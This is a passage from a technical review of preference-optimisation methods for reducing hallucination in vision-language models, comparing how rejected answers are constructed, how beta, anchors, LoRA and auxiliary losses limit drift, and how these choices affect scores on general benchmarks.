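| None (base model) | 62.0 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| All, released BPO weights | 45.3 | 57.8 | 43.3 |
| All, Qiu and colleagues' three runs | 56.8–58.9 | 47.9–55.4 | 44.2–45.3 |
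| Easiest 10% removed | 53.4 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| Easiest 25% removed | 53.3 | 51.1 | 38.3 |
| Easiest 50% removed | 56.3 | 52.2 | 42.7 |

On GQA, all three filtered models score slightly below all three of the team's own unfiltered runs, and on SEED-Bench the two groups score in the same range. One filtered model also scored 1,318.6 on MME perception, lower than any of the unfiltered ones. Filtering seems to restore 8 to 11 points on GQA and lower SEED-Bench scores by another 6 or 7 only when the filtered models are compared with the released weights.

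Filtering reduced hallucination a little further. Qiu and colleagues suggest that its benefit is limited because it throws out useful pairs along with the uninformative ones.

A model trained on half of BPO (90,000 pairs) still scored 14 points below the base model on SEED-Bench. If the number of pairs were the main cause of the drop, halving it should have helped more. But the damage could level off well before 90,000 pairs, so quantity may still be why the sets of 10,000 did less harm. Training a model on 10,000 BPO pairs would show whether quantity explains the difference.

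It is also uncertain whether BPO's pairs are easier than VLFeedback's. The CLIP model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in 77 percent of BPO pairs but only 59 percent of VLFeedback pairs, which suggests that BPO's are easier. LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned the chosen answer the higher probability in 64 percent of BPO pairs and 77 percent of VLFeedback pairs, which suggests the opposite. Easy pairs can therefore explain BPO's larger SEED-Bench losses only if CLIP is the better measure of how easy a pair is.

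### How developers make a rejected answer

The pairs also differ in where the error in the rejected answer comes from. Suppose an accurate caption for the refrigerator photo is "The shelf holds strawberries, milk and a blueberry yogurt". The table shows how six procedures might turn this caption into a preference pair, and how the two answers could differ in ways other than accuracy.

| Procedure | Chosen side | Rejected side | Possible unwanted difference |
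|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (BPO) | The accurate caption | A language model changes "milk" to "eggs" | The error may be one that the trained model would never make |
| Weakened image (BPO) | The accurate caption | A model describes the photo from a weakened view | The two captions have different authors, and the rejected one may be partly or wholly true |
| Human correction (RLHF-V) | A person changes "strawberry yogurt" to "blueberry yogurt" | The model's original caption | The corrected words may be ones that the model rarely uses |
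| GPT-4 rewriting (HA-DPO) | GPT-4 corrects and rewrites the model's caption | GPT-4 rewrites the uncorrected caption | Neither caption is in the model's own words |
| Repeated sampling (RLAIF-V) | The model's attempt with fewer errors | Another attempt with more errors | A labelling mistake can reverse the pair |
| Cropped image (mDPO) | The caption with the full photo | The same caption with a cropped photo | Most of the caption may still fit the cropped photo |

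Error injection gives the developer the most control, because the two captions can be identical except for the false word. Repeated sampling gives the least control but trains the model on its own mistakes.

### Rejected answers and general scores

Wang and colleagues ran one of the few tests of rejected answers that included general benchmarks. In the first round of building the IPA dataset, they sampled answers to the original images and to versions they had blurred, resized or covered with noise. They checked the answers to altered images against a reference answer, as is usual in IPA, whereas BPO's developers automatically reject answers from a weakened view.

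This check matters because a blurred photo often retains enough detail for a model to answer correctly. A developer who rejects every answer generated from a blurred photo therefore trains the model against some true statements, such as "The shelf holds milk" when it does.

They then trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the first-round data with and without the altered images.

| Training data | MMMU | MMStar | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | OCRBench |
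|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.8 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| First round, original images only | 53.4 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 81.3 | 87.0 |
| First round, original and altered images | 54.2 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 84.6 | 87.0 |

Adding the altered images raised four of the five scores and left the fifth unchanged. The gains are small, at about 7 answers on MMMU, 10 on MMStar and 2 on MM-Vet, so no single gain is convincing. Together they make it unlikely that answers to degraded images are harmful in themselves. Both versions still scored below the base model on MM-Vet, which shows that preference training can lower a score even when the developers choose the data to improve general ability.

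The main method in *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to the same masked photo. The researchers also added masked photos to the training data of SENTINEL, an earlier method that, like theirs, compares single sentences. There, each masked photo was the rejected image for a caption of the original photo.

When the masked photos were used as rejected images, 1.5 percent of responses contained invented objects, compared with 4.0 percent for the main method. But the main method scored 0.7 to 1.6 points higher on all four general tests: VQAv2, TextVQA, ScienceQA and MM-Vet. The two models trained on different text, so the difference may not come only from how they used the photos.

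Yang and colleagues offer a plausible reason for this. Suppose a mask hides the yogurt in the refrigerator photo. The image term then lowers the probability of the whole caption for the masked photo, including "strawberries" and "milk", which are still visible. The researchers expect penalizing correct details in this way to make a model more reluctant to give details and to weaken knowledge it gained in earlier training. They did not measure answer length or knowledge separately, so the general scores are the only evidence for either effect.

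The large TextVQA losses of mDPO and Re-Align also fit this explanation, because both methods use rejected images (Re-Align picks similar photos for these). However, both also differ from the other methods in their preference pairs and training settings, and mDPO did not lower MMStar scores in the SymMPO team's matched runs.

Cleaner masks may reduce hallucination while helping to preserve general ability. Masking an object once can leave part of it visible, so the detector may still find it and classify a false sentence as true. When Yang and colleagues repeated the detection and masking until nothing remained, the share of responses with invented objects fell from 9.2 to 4.0 percent, and the ScienceQA score rose from 67.2 to 68.6. A gain of 1.4 points on a single test could be chance, but there is no sign here that reducing hallucination further lowered general ability.

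### What happens when the two answers differ in style

Zhao and colleagues saw the most severe failure when they trained MiniGPT-4 without HA-DPO's rewriting step, which gives both captions the same style. As training went on, the model lost its ability to answer questions and repeated the same word or sentence.

They measured repetition by dividing the number of different word sequences in a description by the total number. A description that repeated one sentence four times would score about 25 percent. The table gives the results for sequences of one and four words.

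| Model | Different single words (%) | Different four-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 before training | 60.0 | 98.0 |
| Styles matched, beta 0.1 | 56.8 | 90.0 |
| Styles not matched, beta 0.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 |
| Styles matched, beta 1.0 | 60.1 | 95.4 |
| Styles not matched, beta 1.0 | 57.2 | 91.8 |

A larger beta prevented most of the collapse, but at 0.1, the value Zhao and colleagues used for their final models, the model was usable only when the styles matched.

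When every rejected answer is in the model's usual style, the model can lower the DPO loss by making that style less probable. But its fluent sentences are also in that style, so if the style becomes improbable enough, the model produces little but repetition.

Zhao and colleagues did not run a general benchmark in this test. A model that repeats itself this much would presumably fail almost any test that requires a written reply. Their results do not show whether a milder mismatch, too weak to cause visible repetition, could lower GQA or MMBench scores by a few points.

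Rewriting also leaves some differences between the answers. In an example from the paper, the model describes skiers on a slope, with trees behind them and a blue sky. GPT-4 marks the sentence about the sky as a hallucination because the human annotations do not mention the sky, whether or not it is in the photo. The first rewrite of the rejected description has 83 words, while the first rewrite of the chosen one has 38. If many pairs are like this, the model could learn to write less and to leave out background details that are in the photo. One example cannot show how common the problem is, but developers could check by comparing the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

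Yu and colleagues did make that check for RLAIF-V. They dropped pairs in which the chosen answer was too short, until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word.

### Human corrections and the model's own answers

Yu and colleagues tested whether the source of the chosen answer matters. Using the images and prompts from the RLHF-V dataset, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of chosen and rejected answers. In the original set, the chosen answers were human corrections of answers from a small group of other models. In the second, made with the RLAIF-V procedure, LLaVA-1.5 wrote both answers. The third paired the rejected answers from the second set with the human-corrected answers from the first.

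| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Responses with invented objects (%) | AMBER yes-or-no accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5 | 73.5 |
| Human-corrected | Other models' | 28.5 | 76.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5's own | LLaVA-1.5's own | 10.1 | 80.1 |
| Human-corrected | LLaVA-1.5's own | 25.7 | 73.3 |

Replacing the model's own chosen answers with human-corrected ones raised the share of responses with invented objects from 10.1 to 25.7 percent and cancelled training's whole gain on AMBER's yes-or-no questions. Yu and colleagues say the human-corrected answers were of higher quality, but suggest that mixing two sources adds superficial patterns that the model learns instead of accuracy. The collapse of MiniGPT-4 is an extreme case of the same problem.

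This experiment is the clearest evidence in these papers that on-policy pairs reduce hallucination more than mixed ones. It does not show that on-policy pairs do less harm to general ability, because Yu and colleagues measured only hallucination here. Their MMStar gain for RLAIF-V comes from the full training procedure, and they report no matching run on human-corrected answers.

Another of their experiments suggests that both answers in a pair should come from the same model, but that it need not be the model being trained. They trained four other models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, on pairs that OmniLMM-12B had generated and judged during its own first round. Hallucination fell in those models too, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM. The data were entirely off-policy for them, but the two answers in each pair still shared a style.

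IPA gives similar evidence on general benchmarks, where training on answers from Qwen2-VL also improved Qwen2.5-VL. But the full IPA set harmed LLaVA-1.5, which suggests that training on another model's answers is riskier when the trained model is much weaker than the one that wrote them.

Wang and colleagues also found that using a reference answer can make sampled answers worse as training data. For the hardest questions, they showed the reference to the model that wrote the answers. Some of the answers merely imitated it, and the average over seven benchmarks was 69.8. When they instead showed the reference to a second model, which used it to criticise and revise the answers, the average was 70.5. Much of the difference came from MM-Vet, where the scores were 62.7 and 64.2, a gap of only about three questions. The result is therefore suggestive at best, but it agrees with the other evidence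 that borrowed wording makes poor training data.

Released models show no clear advantage for on-policy data on general benchmarks. RLAIF-V, which uses on-policy pairs, did slightly better on MMStar than OPA-DPO, which starts from corrected answers. But its VQAv2 score dropped more than that of HA-DPO, which uses answers rewritten by GPT-4. The larger drop may come from heavier training, since RLAIF-V trained for four rounds of four epochs each and reduced hallucination far more.

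### Other tests that measured only hallucination

Yu and colleagues also compared sources of feedback using equal amounts of data. Evaluators who checked samples agreed with the labels on 92.3 percent of VLFeedback's pairs and 96.7 percent of RLAIF-V's. The share of responses with invented objects fell to 37.9 percent with VLFeedback and 20.6 percent with RLAIF-V. Better labels could explain some of that difference. But when the smaller OmniLMM labelled the pairs for RLAIF-V, evaluators agreed with only 90.0 percent, and the share of responses with invented objects was still lower than with VLFeedback, at 33.0 percent. More accurate labels evidently don't guarantee a better result when other models have written the answers.

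The labelling method still affects how much a model hallucinates after training. When Yu and colleagues asked the labelling model for a single overall score instead of checking each claim, agreement fell to 66.7 percent. After training on those pairs, 53.1 percent of responses contained invented objects, almost the same as before.

Wrong labels may also explain a result from Qiu and colleagues, who trained on each difficulty quarter of BPO separately. The second-hardest quarter did better than the hardest on several measures, although the hardest pairs should have taught the model most. The researchers attribute this to confusing or wrong pairs in the hardest quarter, including some where the "rejected" answer was correct. A pair can look difficult because it requires close attention to the image or because it has no right answer, and a small difference in score does not distinguish the two.

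Training on either of the two quarters of the dataset that CLIP ranked hardest reduced hallucination on Object HalBench about as much as training on the full dataset had for the released BPO weights. A developer who wants to limit side effects could therefore start with far fewer pairs, though whether this helps general scores is untested.

Fu and colleagues compared three kinds of rejected caption for HDPO. To produce captions that rely on the wrong parts of an image, they kept only the 500 image tokens that received the least attention. To produce errors typical of long text, they cut the last two sentences from a good caption and had the model continue it repeatedly. To produce conflicts between text and image, they put false statements at the start of the prompt. After training with all three kinds, 16.6 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained an invented object. The share was 28.4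 percent without the low-attention captions and 51.2 percent with only the text-image conflict captions, about the same as before training.

The dataset also shrank from 22,000 pairs to 12,000 and then 6,000. Fu and colleagues separately found that more data reduced hallucination when the proportions stayed the same, so quantity must explain part of the difference. A proper comparison of the three kinds would need equal numbers of each.

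### Captions, questions and reasoning

If training on captions alone damages other skills, adding questions, text reading or reasoning to the data should limit the harm. The evidence is mixed. HDPO's 22,000 pairs are all image descriptions, but training LLaVA-1.5-7B on them also improved its yes-or-no answers. Its F1 score on AMBER's questions rose from 74.5 to 84.1, and its POPE score rose from 86.1 to 86.8.

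SeVa, a method whose pairs are mostly questions and answers, gave the same F1 score on AMBER's questions, but the share of captions with invented objects rose from 51.2 to 54.6 percent. In this comparison, only learning from captions carried over to the other task. The mix of tasks may not be the reason, because the two datasets also differ in how the developers made the rejected answers.

The mix of descriptions and questions also differed between BPO and VLFeedback, which Qiu and colleagues compared. They report how often CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 prefer the chosen answer, both for each type of prompt and overall. If the overall rates are averages over all pairs, they imply that descriptions make up roughly 60 percent of BPO but about 13 percent of VLFeedback, and that questions make up nearly all the rest. This difference could help explain why BPO lowered SEED-Bench scores more, but not why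 VLFeedback lowered MME perception scores more.

Training on BPO seems to encourage fuller descriptions. When Fu and colleagues asked for 800-word descriptions, the BPO model mentioned 65.1 percent of the annotated objects in AMBER's images, compared with 54.4 percent for the base model. The share of descriptions containing a hallucination also rose, from 45.1 to 55.3 percent. The same tendency could cause answer-format failures on GQA, a benchmark Fu and colleagues did not run.

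A model's score on a task can fall even when the training mix includes that task. RLAIF-V lost points on VQAv2 and TextVQA, and OPPO lost points on text in document images, although both were trained on similar questions. A likely reason is that preference training rewards the form of the chosen answers as well as their content. In RLAIF-V, the chosen answers are those with fewer false claims, whether or not they have the one- or two-word form used in VQAv2.

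IPA shows that a broad mix of prompts can work. They come from more than a dozen collections, including GQA, VQAv2, ChartQA, DocVQA and ScienceQA. Wang and colleagues turned some of the multiple-choice questions into open ones and favoured informative answers. For "Is there a cat in the image?", they would prefer a sentence that says where the cat is to a plain "Yes". Qwen2-VL still gained 11 points on MME perception and 1 on POPE, although both tests use yes-or-no questions.

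MMPR, which concentrates on reasoning and uses correct final answers to help choose the preferred responses, had mixed effects on the same model. The task mix may not fully explain the difference from IPA's results, because IPA also checks its answers differently and took many of them from Qwen2-VL itself. Wang and colleagues did not train on caption-only data built by the IPA procedure, so the effect of the task mix remains unknown.

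## Experiments on beta and other limits on drift

Another way to protect general ability is to keep the trained model close to its reference model. Developers usually do this by raising beta, but they can also mix in ordinary instruction training, update fewer weights or stop early. In the one beta sweep that included general benchmarks, a higher beta seemed to recover part of the loss on SEED-Bench but little of the loss on MME perception. Few experiments have tested the other methods on general benchmarks.

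### Why beta values from different papers are not comparable

| Method | Beta | Learning rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO, MiniGPT-4 | 0.1 | 1e-4 | 1,000 updates |
| HA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1 | 2e-6 | 1 |
| RLHF-V | 0.5 | 5e-7 | 7 |
| RLAIF-V | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 4 in each of 4 rounds |
| mDPO | 0.1 | 1e-5 | 3 |
| DA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.2, times 1 to 2 | 2e-6 | 1 |

Three of these methods use a beta of 0.1, but their models may have drifted very different distances from their starting points. Wang and colleagues trained their mDPO model on 10,000 pairs in batches of 32, for about 940 updates. RLAIF-V used batches of 8 and up to 8,000 pairs per round, for up to 16,000 updates in all, at a twentieth of mDPO's learning rate.

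RLAIF-V also starts each round from the latest model, which presumably becomes the new reference. If so, beta limits drift within each round but not over all of training. If an answer's log-probability changed by 20 nats in the same direction in each of four rounds, it would end up 80 nats from its value under the base model.

RLHF-V has the highest beta in the table but probably not the tightest limit on drift, because Yu and colleagues average log-probabilities over the answer instead of summing them. In the earlier example of a 64-token answer, the 8 corrected tokens have a weight of 5 each, and all the weights sum to 96. A change of 1 nat in the corrected tokens' total log-probability therefore moves the average by 5/96, or 0.052. For these tokens, RLHF-V's beta of 0.5 thus acts like a beta of 0.5 × 0.052, or 0.026, in ordinary DPO.

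Even with the same loss, a larger beta does not always mean less drift. Each pair's weight in the update is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$, where $M$ is the margin. At a margin of zero, the weight is 0.05 for a beta of 0.1 and 0.10 for a beta of 0.2, so the larger beta produces larger updates at first. The two weights are equal at a margin of about 9 nats, and at 22 nats the larger beta gives only a quarter of the smaller one's weight. In a short run whose margins stay below 9 nats, raising beta could therefore move the model further from its reference. Optimisers such as Adam reduce this effect by rescaling the updates, but the larger beta's weight still shrinks sooner as margins grow.

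A developer could avoid these problems by measuring drift directly, as the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model on GQA or SEED-Bench questions, and comparing it with the change in score. Beta is a training setting and cannot substitute for that measurement.

### HA-DPO's sweep from 0.3 to 1.0

Zhao and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 with six values of beta. They measured the share of hallucinated sentences on a subset of their 200 test images. They also measured repetition, using the share of distinct word sequences.

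| Beta | Hallucinated sentences (%) | Different single words (%) | Different four-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 87.9 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 90.0 |
| 0.5 | 52.3 | 59.0 | 91.8 |
| 0.6 | 51.4 | 60.1 | 93.1 |
| 0.8 | 52.3 | 59.0 | 91.8 |
| 1.0 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 94.6 |

Hallucination was lowest at a beta of 0.6 and higher at both ends of the tested range. Zhao and colleagues explain that a low beta makes training unstable, while a high beta keeps the model so close to the reference model that it can't learn to tell accurate descriptions from invented ones.

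The rows for 0.5 and 0.8 are identical, including the two columns left out here, so one is probably a copying error. The word-sequence figures rise steadily with beta except at 0.8, which suggests the 0.8 row is the wrong one. The true minimum could then be at 0.8 instead of 0.6.

The sweep also lacks a score for the untrained model on the same subset. On all 200 images, 47.3 percent of the untrained model's sentences contained a hallucination, which is lower than any figure in the table. The subset may have been harder, but without a baseline there is no way to tell which values of beta reduced hallucination.

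For their main models, Zhao and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, which is below all six values in their sweep and which their own explanation would suggest is unstable. They give no reason for this choice in their discussion of the sweep. They ran no general benchmark at any of the six values, so the sweep provides only indirect evidence about the alignment tax. Descriptions became less repetitive as beta rose, and a beta of 1.0 largely prevented the collapse that mismatched writing styles had caused at 0.1. A high beta can evidently protect a model from severe damage to its writing, but a loss of a few points on MMBench or GQA may have other causes.

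### A sweep with general benchmarks

In the more useful test, Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the BPO data with plain DPO at three values of beta and evaluated each model on GQA, SEED-Bench and MME. For a beta of 0.1, they list the weights that BPO's developers released.

| Beta | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | MME cognition | Responses with invented objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
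| No preference training | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1,510.7 | 307.5 | 54.7 |
| 0.1 (released weights) | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1,409.4 | 315.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 1,369.1 | 299.6 | 44.2 |
| 0.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 1,387.1 | 310.7 | 45.3 |
| 0.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 1,402.4 | 312.3 | 45.3 |

Among the three models that Qiu and colleagues trained themselves, those with a higher beta lost less on general benchmarks. When beta increased from 0.2 to 0.4, the SEED-Bench score rose by 7.5 points, MME perception by 33 and MME cognition by 13, while GQA hardly changed. The share of responses with invented objects also rose, by about 1 percentage point. One would expect this trade-off if a higher beta keeps the model closer to its reference.

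However, each row is a single run, and other runs with this recipe have differed by 6 to 9 points on SEED-Bench for no obvious reason. The released weights also don't fit the pattern, since they have the lowest beta but the highest SEED-Bench score of the four trained models. But a different team trained them, so they are weak evidence for or against an effect of beta.

Even if the trend is real, at a beta of 0.4 the model still scored 11 points below the base model on SEED-Bench and 108 below on MME perception. Extending the sweep to 1.0 or beyond would show whether a higher beta can eliminate these losses while still reducing hallucination.

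Beta can also affect how much a model describes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), the paper on CHAIR-DPO, varies beta and finds that lower hallucination consistently comes with lower coverage of the objects in the image. A developer who chose beta only to reduce hallucination could therefore end up with a model that mentions fewer objects.

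### How DA-DPO sets beta for each pair

DA-DPO gives every preference pair its own beta, which is higher for pairs that are easy to tell apart. Qiu and colleagues calculate it before training from the CLIP gap and the model gap, which show how strongly CLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B each favour the chosen answer:

1. They convert each gap to a number between 0 and 1 according to where it falls on a bell curve fitted to the whole dataset. A pair with an average gap gets 0.5.
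2. They average the two numbers, giving more weight to whichever model more often ranks the chosen answer first. For BPO, the weights are 53 percent for CLIP and 47 percent for LLaVA.

If $\hat c$ and $\hat m$ are the two converted gaps, the multiplier and the loss for one pair are

$$\hat\beta = 1 + 0.53\,\hat c + 0.47\,\hat m, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,\beta\,M\big)$$

The added 1 keeps the multiplier between 1 and 2. Without it, a pair with two very low scores would have a beta near zero, which Qiu and colleagues say could make training collapse.

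Suppose the chosen caption for the refrigerator photo mentions a blueberry yogurt. A rejected caption about a motorcycle would be easy to rule out and might get 0.9 on both scores, for a multiplier of 1.9. A rejected caption that only changed "blueberry" to "strawberry" might get 0.1 on both, for a multiplier of 1.1.

The multiplier changes the margin required to reach a given preference probability. The loss assigns the chosen answer a 95 percent preference probability when $\hat\beta\beta M$ reaches 2.94. With beta at 0.2, this requires a margin of about 7.7 nats for the motorcycle pair and 13.4 for the yogurt pair, compared with 14.7 for both under plain DPO. DA-DPO therefore requires a smaller margin than plain DPO on every pair, and about half the margin on the easiest ones.

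Qiu and colleagues describe this as down-weighting easy pairs, which is true only after the margins have grown. At a margin of zero, the motorcycle pair has a weight of 0.19 in the update and the yogurt pair 0.11. Above a margin of a little over 4 nats, the yogurt pair has the larger weight, and by 13.4 nats the motorcycle pair has only about a fifth of the yogurt pair's weight. The model learns easy distinctions quickly, and later updates change them little, which is consistent with the slower growth of rewards on easy pairs over the whole run.

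### DA-DPO's gains over plain DPO

Each cell below gives the DA-DPO model's score, followed in brackets by its difference from plain DPO and then from the base model.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 59.8 (+14.5; −2.2) | 61.5 (+0.6; −1.5) | 59.2 (+4.2; −0.4) |
| SEED-Bench | 64.8 (+7.0; −1.3) | 61.4 (+7.9; −6.1) | 75.6 (+1.9; −0.2) |
| MME perception | 1,406.6 (−2.8; −104.1) | 1,474.2 (+23.6; −22.5) | 1,551.4 (+6.0; −29.0) |
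| MME cognition | 323.2 (+8.2; +15.7) | 276.4 (0.0; −32.5) | 381.8 (+17.2; −24.6) |
| LLaVA-Bench | 75.4 (+4.9; +11.6) | 74.5 (+0.4; +3.3) | 73.7 (+0.8; −6.3) |
| Responses with invented objects (%) | 39.7 (−3.6; −15.0) | 37.0 (−2.0; −19.3) | 28.0 (−6.3; −13.3) |

DA-DPO beat plain DPO on 13 of the 15 general scores. It also reduced hallucination on Object HalBench more for all three models, so the smaller general losses did not come from learning less about hallucination. OneVision recovered nearly all of its loss on GQA and SEED-Bench. But 12 of the 15 scores were still below the base model's, as many as with plain DPO, and the 7B model recovered none of its 101-point loss on MME perception.

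The largest gain in the table, 14.5 points on GQA, exaggerates the method's effect because Qiu and colleagues tuned beta only for DA-DPO. For the 7B model, they chose 0.2 because DA-DPO performed best there on the benchmarks they report. Their plain DPO baseline is BPO's released weights, which have a reported beta of 0.1.

Their sweep makes a fairer comparison possible. The table below shows DA-DPO's score minus plain DPO's for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

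| DA-DPO's beta | Plain DPO's beta | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | MME cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 (released weights) | +14.5 | +7.0 | −2.8 | +8.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | +1.3 | +16.9 | +37.5 | +23.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | +3.7 | +27.1 | +4.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | +6.8 | −24.2 | −5.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | +3.0 | +10.1 | +19.5 | +12.5 |

At equal values of beta, the GQA gain almost disappears, but DA-DPO still gains 4 to 17 points on SEED-Bench. The last row accounts for DA-DPO's multiplier on beta, which should average about 1.5 if the gaps follow a bell curve. With beta set to 0.2, DA-DPO would then have an average beta of about 0.3. It scores 3 points higher on GQA and 10 points higher on SEED-Bench than plain DPO at 0.3, so a higher average beta alone doesn't explain the SEED-Bench gain in these runs.

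It is less clear that the difficulty ranking explains this. DA-DPO reached 63.8 on SEED-Bench using only the CLIP score and 64.3 using only the model score. Fixed mixtures of the two, from 20 to 80 percent CLIP, gave between 62.8 and 64.0. Yet Qiu and colleagues report that the two scores have no significant positive correlation, so they must often disagree about which pairs are easy. If an accurate ranking were essential, two rankings this different should not have scored so similarly.

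Both rankings could contain useful information about different pairs, or varying beta between pairs could help regardless of which pairs get the higher value. Randomly shuffling the multipliers among the pairs would distinguish these explanations, because it would keep their range and average but remove the link to difficulty. Each version would also need to be run with several seeds.

MME perception scores, by contrast, were 97 to 142 points below the base model's in all eight models in the sweep, four with each method. Neither the average size of beta nor its distribution among pairs made much difference. The drop could reflect a change in yes-or-no answering or a real loss of perception, but it apparently happens at every setting in this range.

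### The anchor in mDPO

The anchor in mDPO is meant to counter likelihood displacement, and it only limits drift that makes the chosen answer less probable. With standard settings, it pushes the answer's probability up with a weight of 0.088 if the answer has lost 20 nats, 0.05 if it has not changed, and 0.012 if it has gained 20 nats. The weight is never negative, so the anchor keeps pushing the answer up even when it is already far more probable than it was. The model can therefore move far from its reference by making chosen answers more probable.

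Wang and colleagues tested the anchor on Bunny. Adding it to plain DPO lowered the share of Object HalBench responses with invented objects by only 4 points. Adding it to a version that already had the image term lowered the share from 34.3 to 27.0 percent and raised the MMHal-Bench rating from 2.50 to 2.96 out of 6. The anchor therefore seems to work better with the image term, though these are again single runs.

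Adding more anchors did not help much. When Wang and colleagues added one that pushes rejected answers below their original probability, the share of responses with invented objects rose slightly, to 29.3 percent. Adding another anchor for rejected images raised it to 34.7 percent.

None of these tests included a general benchmark. The closest evidence comes from SymMPO, whose MMStar score rose when its developers removed a similar term. mDPO also gained on MMStar in the same team's matched runs, but those runs added its anchor and the image term together, so they don't show that the anchor helped.

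OPPO limits drift more directly, token by token. This may explain why it lost slightly less than plain DPO on reading text in document images, but OPPO's other changes could also be the reason. PEA-DPO has no reference model, yet its general scores changed little, so the fixed targets in its loss may sometimes limit drift as a reference model would.

### Continuing the instruction training

An added instruction-tuning loss can protect tasks that the preference pairs do not cover. HA-DPO's full objective is

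$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\sum \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where the sum covers prompts $x$ and answers $y$ from the model's earlier instruction data. If those data include short answers about colours and counts, the second term keeps such answers probable while the first changes the captions.

HA-DPO used this loss for only one of its three models, MiniGPT-4. The $\lambda$ of 0.5 is large compared with the weight on the preference pairs. At a beta of 0.1, a pair's weight starts at 0.05 and shrinks as its margin grows. If both losses sum log-probabilities over tokens, as the formulas do, the instruction examples have ten times the weight of the preference pairs at the start and about fifty times by a margin of 22 nats. The ratio would be different in an implementation that averages over tokens.

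At that weight, instruction training could account for much of MiniGPT-4's gain on MME. LLaVA-1.5, whose MME scores fell, was trained without the added instruction-training loss. This contrast fits the idea that the added loss prevents an alignment tax, but the two models also differed in starting ability, learning rate and tendency to answer "yes".

Zhao and colleagues did not test different values of $\lambda$ on the same model. Training LLaVA-1.5 with the added loss would have shown whether its 42-point fall on MME cognition disappeared, and training MiniGPT-4 with the added loss but no preference pairs would have shown how much of its gain remained. InstructGPT shows that this approach can work for text, but these experiments do not measure its benefit for vision-language models trained to hallucinate less.

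### Training fewer weights

For each weight matrix it modifies, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent of the matrix's 16.8 million. This restricts how training can change the model, which might help preserve its other abilities.

LoRA doesn't guarantee a small change, however. Standard LoRA multiplies the update it adds to the model's weights by a scaling factor, alpha divided by the rank. HA-DPO and DA-DPO both trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA at a learning rate of 2e-6. HA-DPO used an alpha of 128 and a rank of 256, for a factor of 0.5, while DA-DPO used an alpha of 256 and a rank of 32, for a factor of 8. DA-DPO's factor is 16 times as large, though HA-DPO's higher rank offsets part of the difference. This may be another reason why HA-DPO's MME perception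 score fell by only 8 points, while the scores of the models in the DA-DPO paper fell by about 100 points or more. The DA-DPO runs also used more than ten times as many pairs.

Low-rank training does not prevent an alignment tax, because plain DPO's largest losses on SEED-Bench occurred with LoRA. OneVision's smaller losses can't be attributed to full training, because its base model and learning rate also differed. To isolate the effect of low-rank training, a developer would train one model both ways on the same pairs, adjust the learning rates until hallucination fell by the same amount, and then compare GQA and SEED-Bench scores. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor the HA-DPO and mDPO papers report that comparison.

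### Early stopping and weight averaging

Stopping early limits drift by making fewer updates. The closest test that included a general benchmark used ordinary fine-tuning. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on questions designed to expose hallucination, holding back a fifth of them for testing. One pass over the data preserved the MME score best, while more passes led to overfitting. A learning rate that was too high or too low reduced performance on both MME and the hallucination questions. Smaller updates should normally leave a model closer to where it began, so the drop at low learning rates suggests that distance from the base model may not be the whole explanation.

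Preference training may behave differently, because its loss also makes rejected answers less likely. In Qiu and colleagues' runs, general scores fell after a single pass over 180,000 pairs. Yu and colleagues trained RLAIF-V for four passes in each of four rounds, yet found a small gain on MMStar. The number of passes is a poor guide to whether scores will fall unless the dataset size and learning rate are also known.

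Qiu and colleagues tracked rewards during training and Zhao and colleagues tracked repetition, but neither team plotted general scores such as GQA or MME at successive checkpoints. If most of the reduction in hallucination came early and most of the general loss came late, stopping early would be an easy remedy. If both came at the same time, stopping early would limit the general loss only by giving up some of the reduction in hallucination. A developer who chose a checkpoint by its general scores would need separate questions for the final test, since picking the best of ten checkpoints on MMStar would inflate its MMStar score.

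Weight averaging would explore the same trade-off after training has finished. The averaged model has weights

$$\theta_a = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + a\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

where $a$ runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the trained one. With LoRA, this only requires multiplying the added matrices' product by $a$, so a developer could test five or ten values without any further training. The main experiments on HA-DPO, RLHF-V, RLAIF-V, mDPO and DA-DPO do not include it. Because anyone can download the BPO weights and LLaVA-1.5-7B, another team could run GQA, SEED-Bench and Object HalBench on mixtures of the two and find out whether the 17-point loss on GQA shrinks faster than the benefit.
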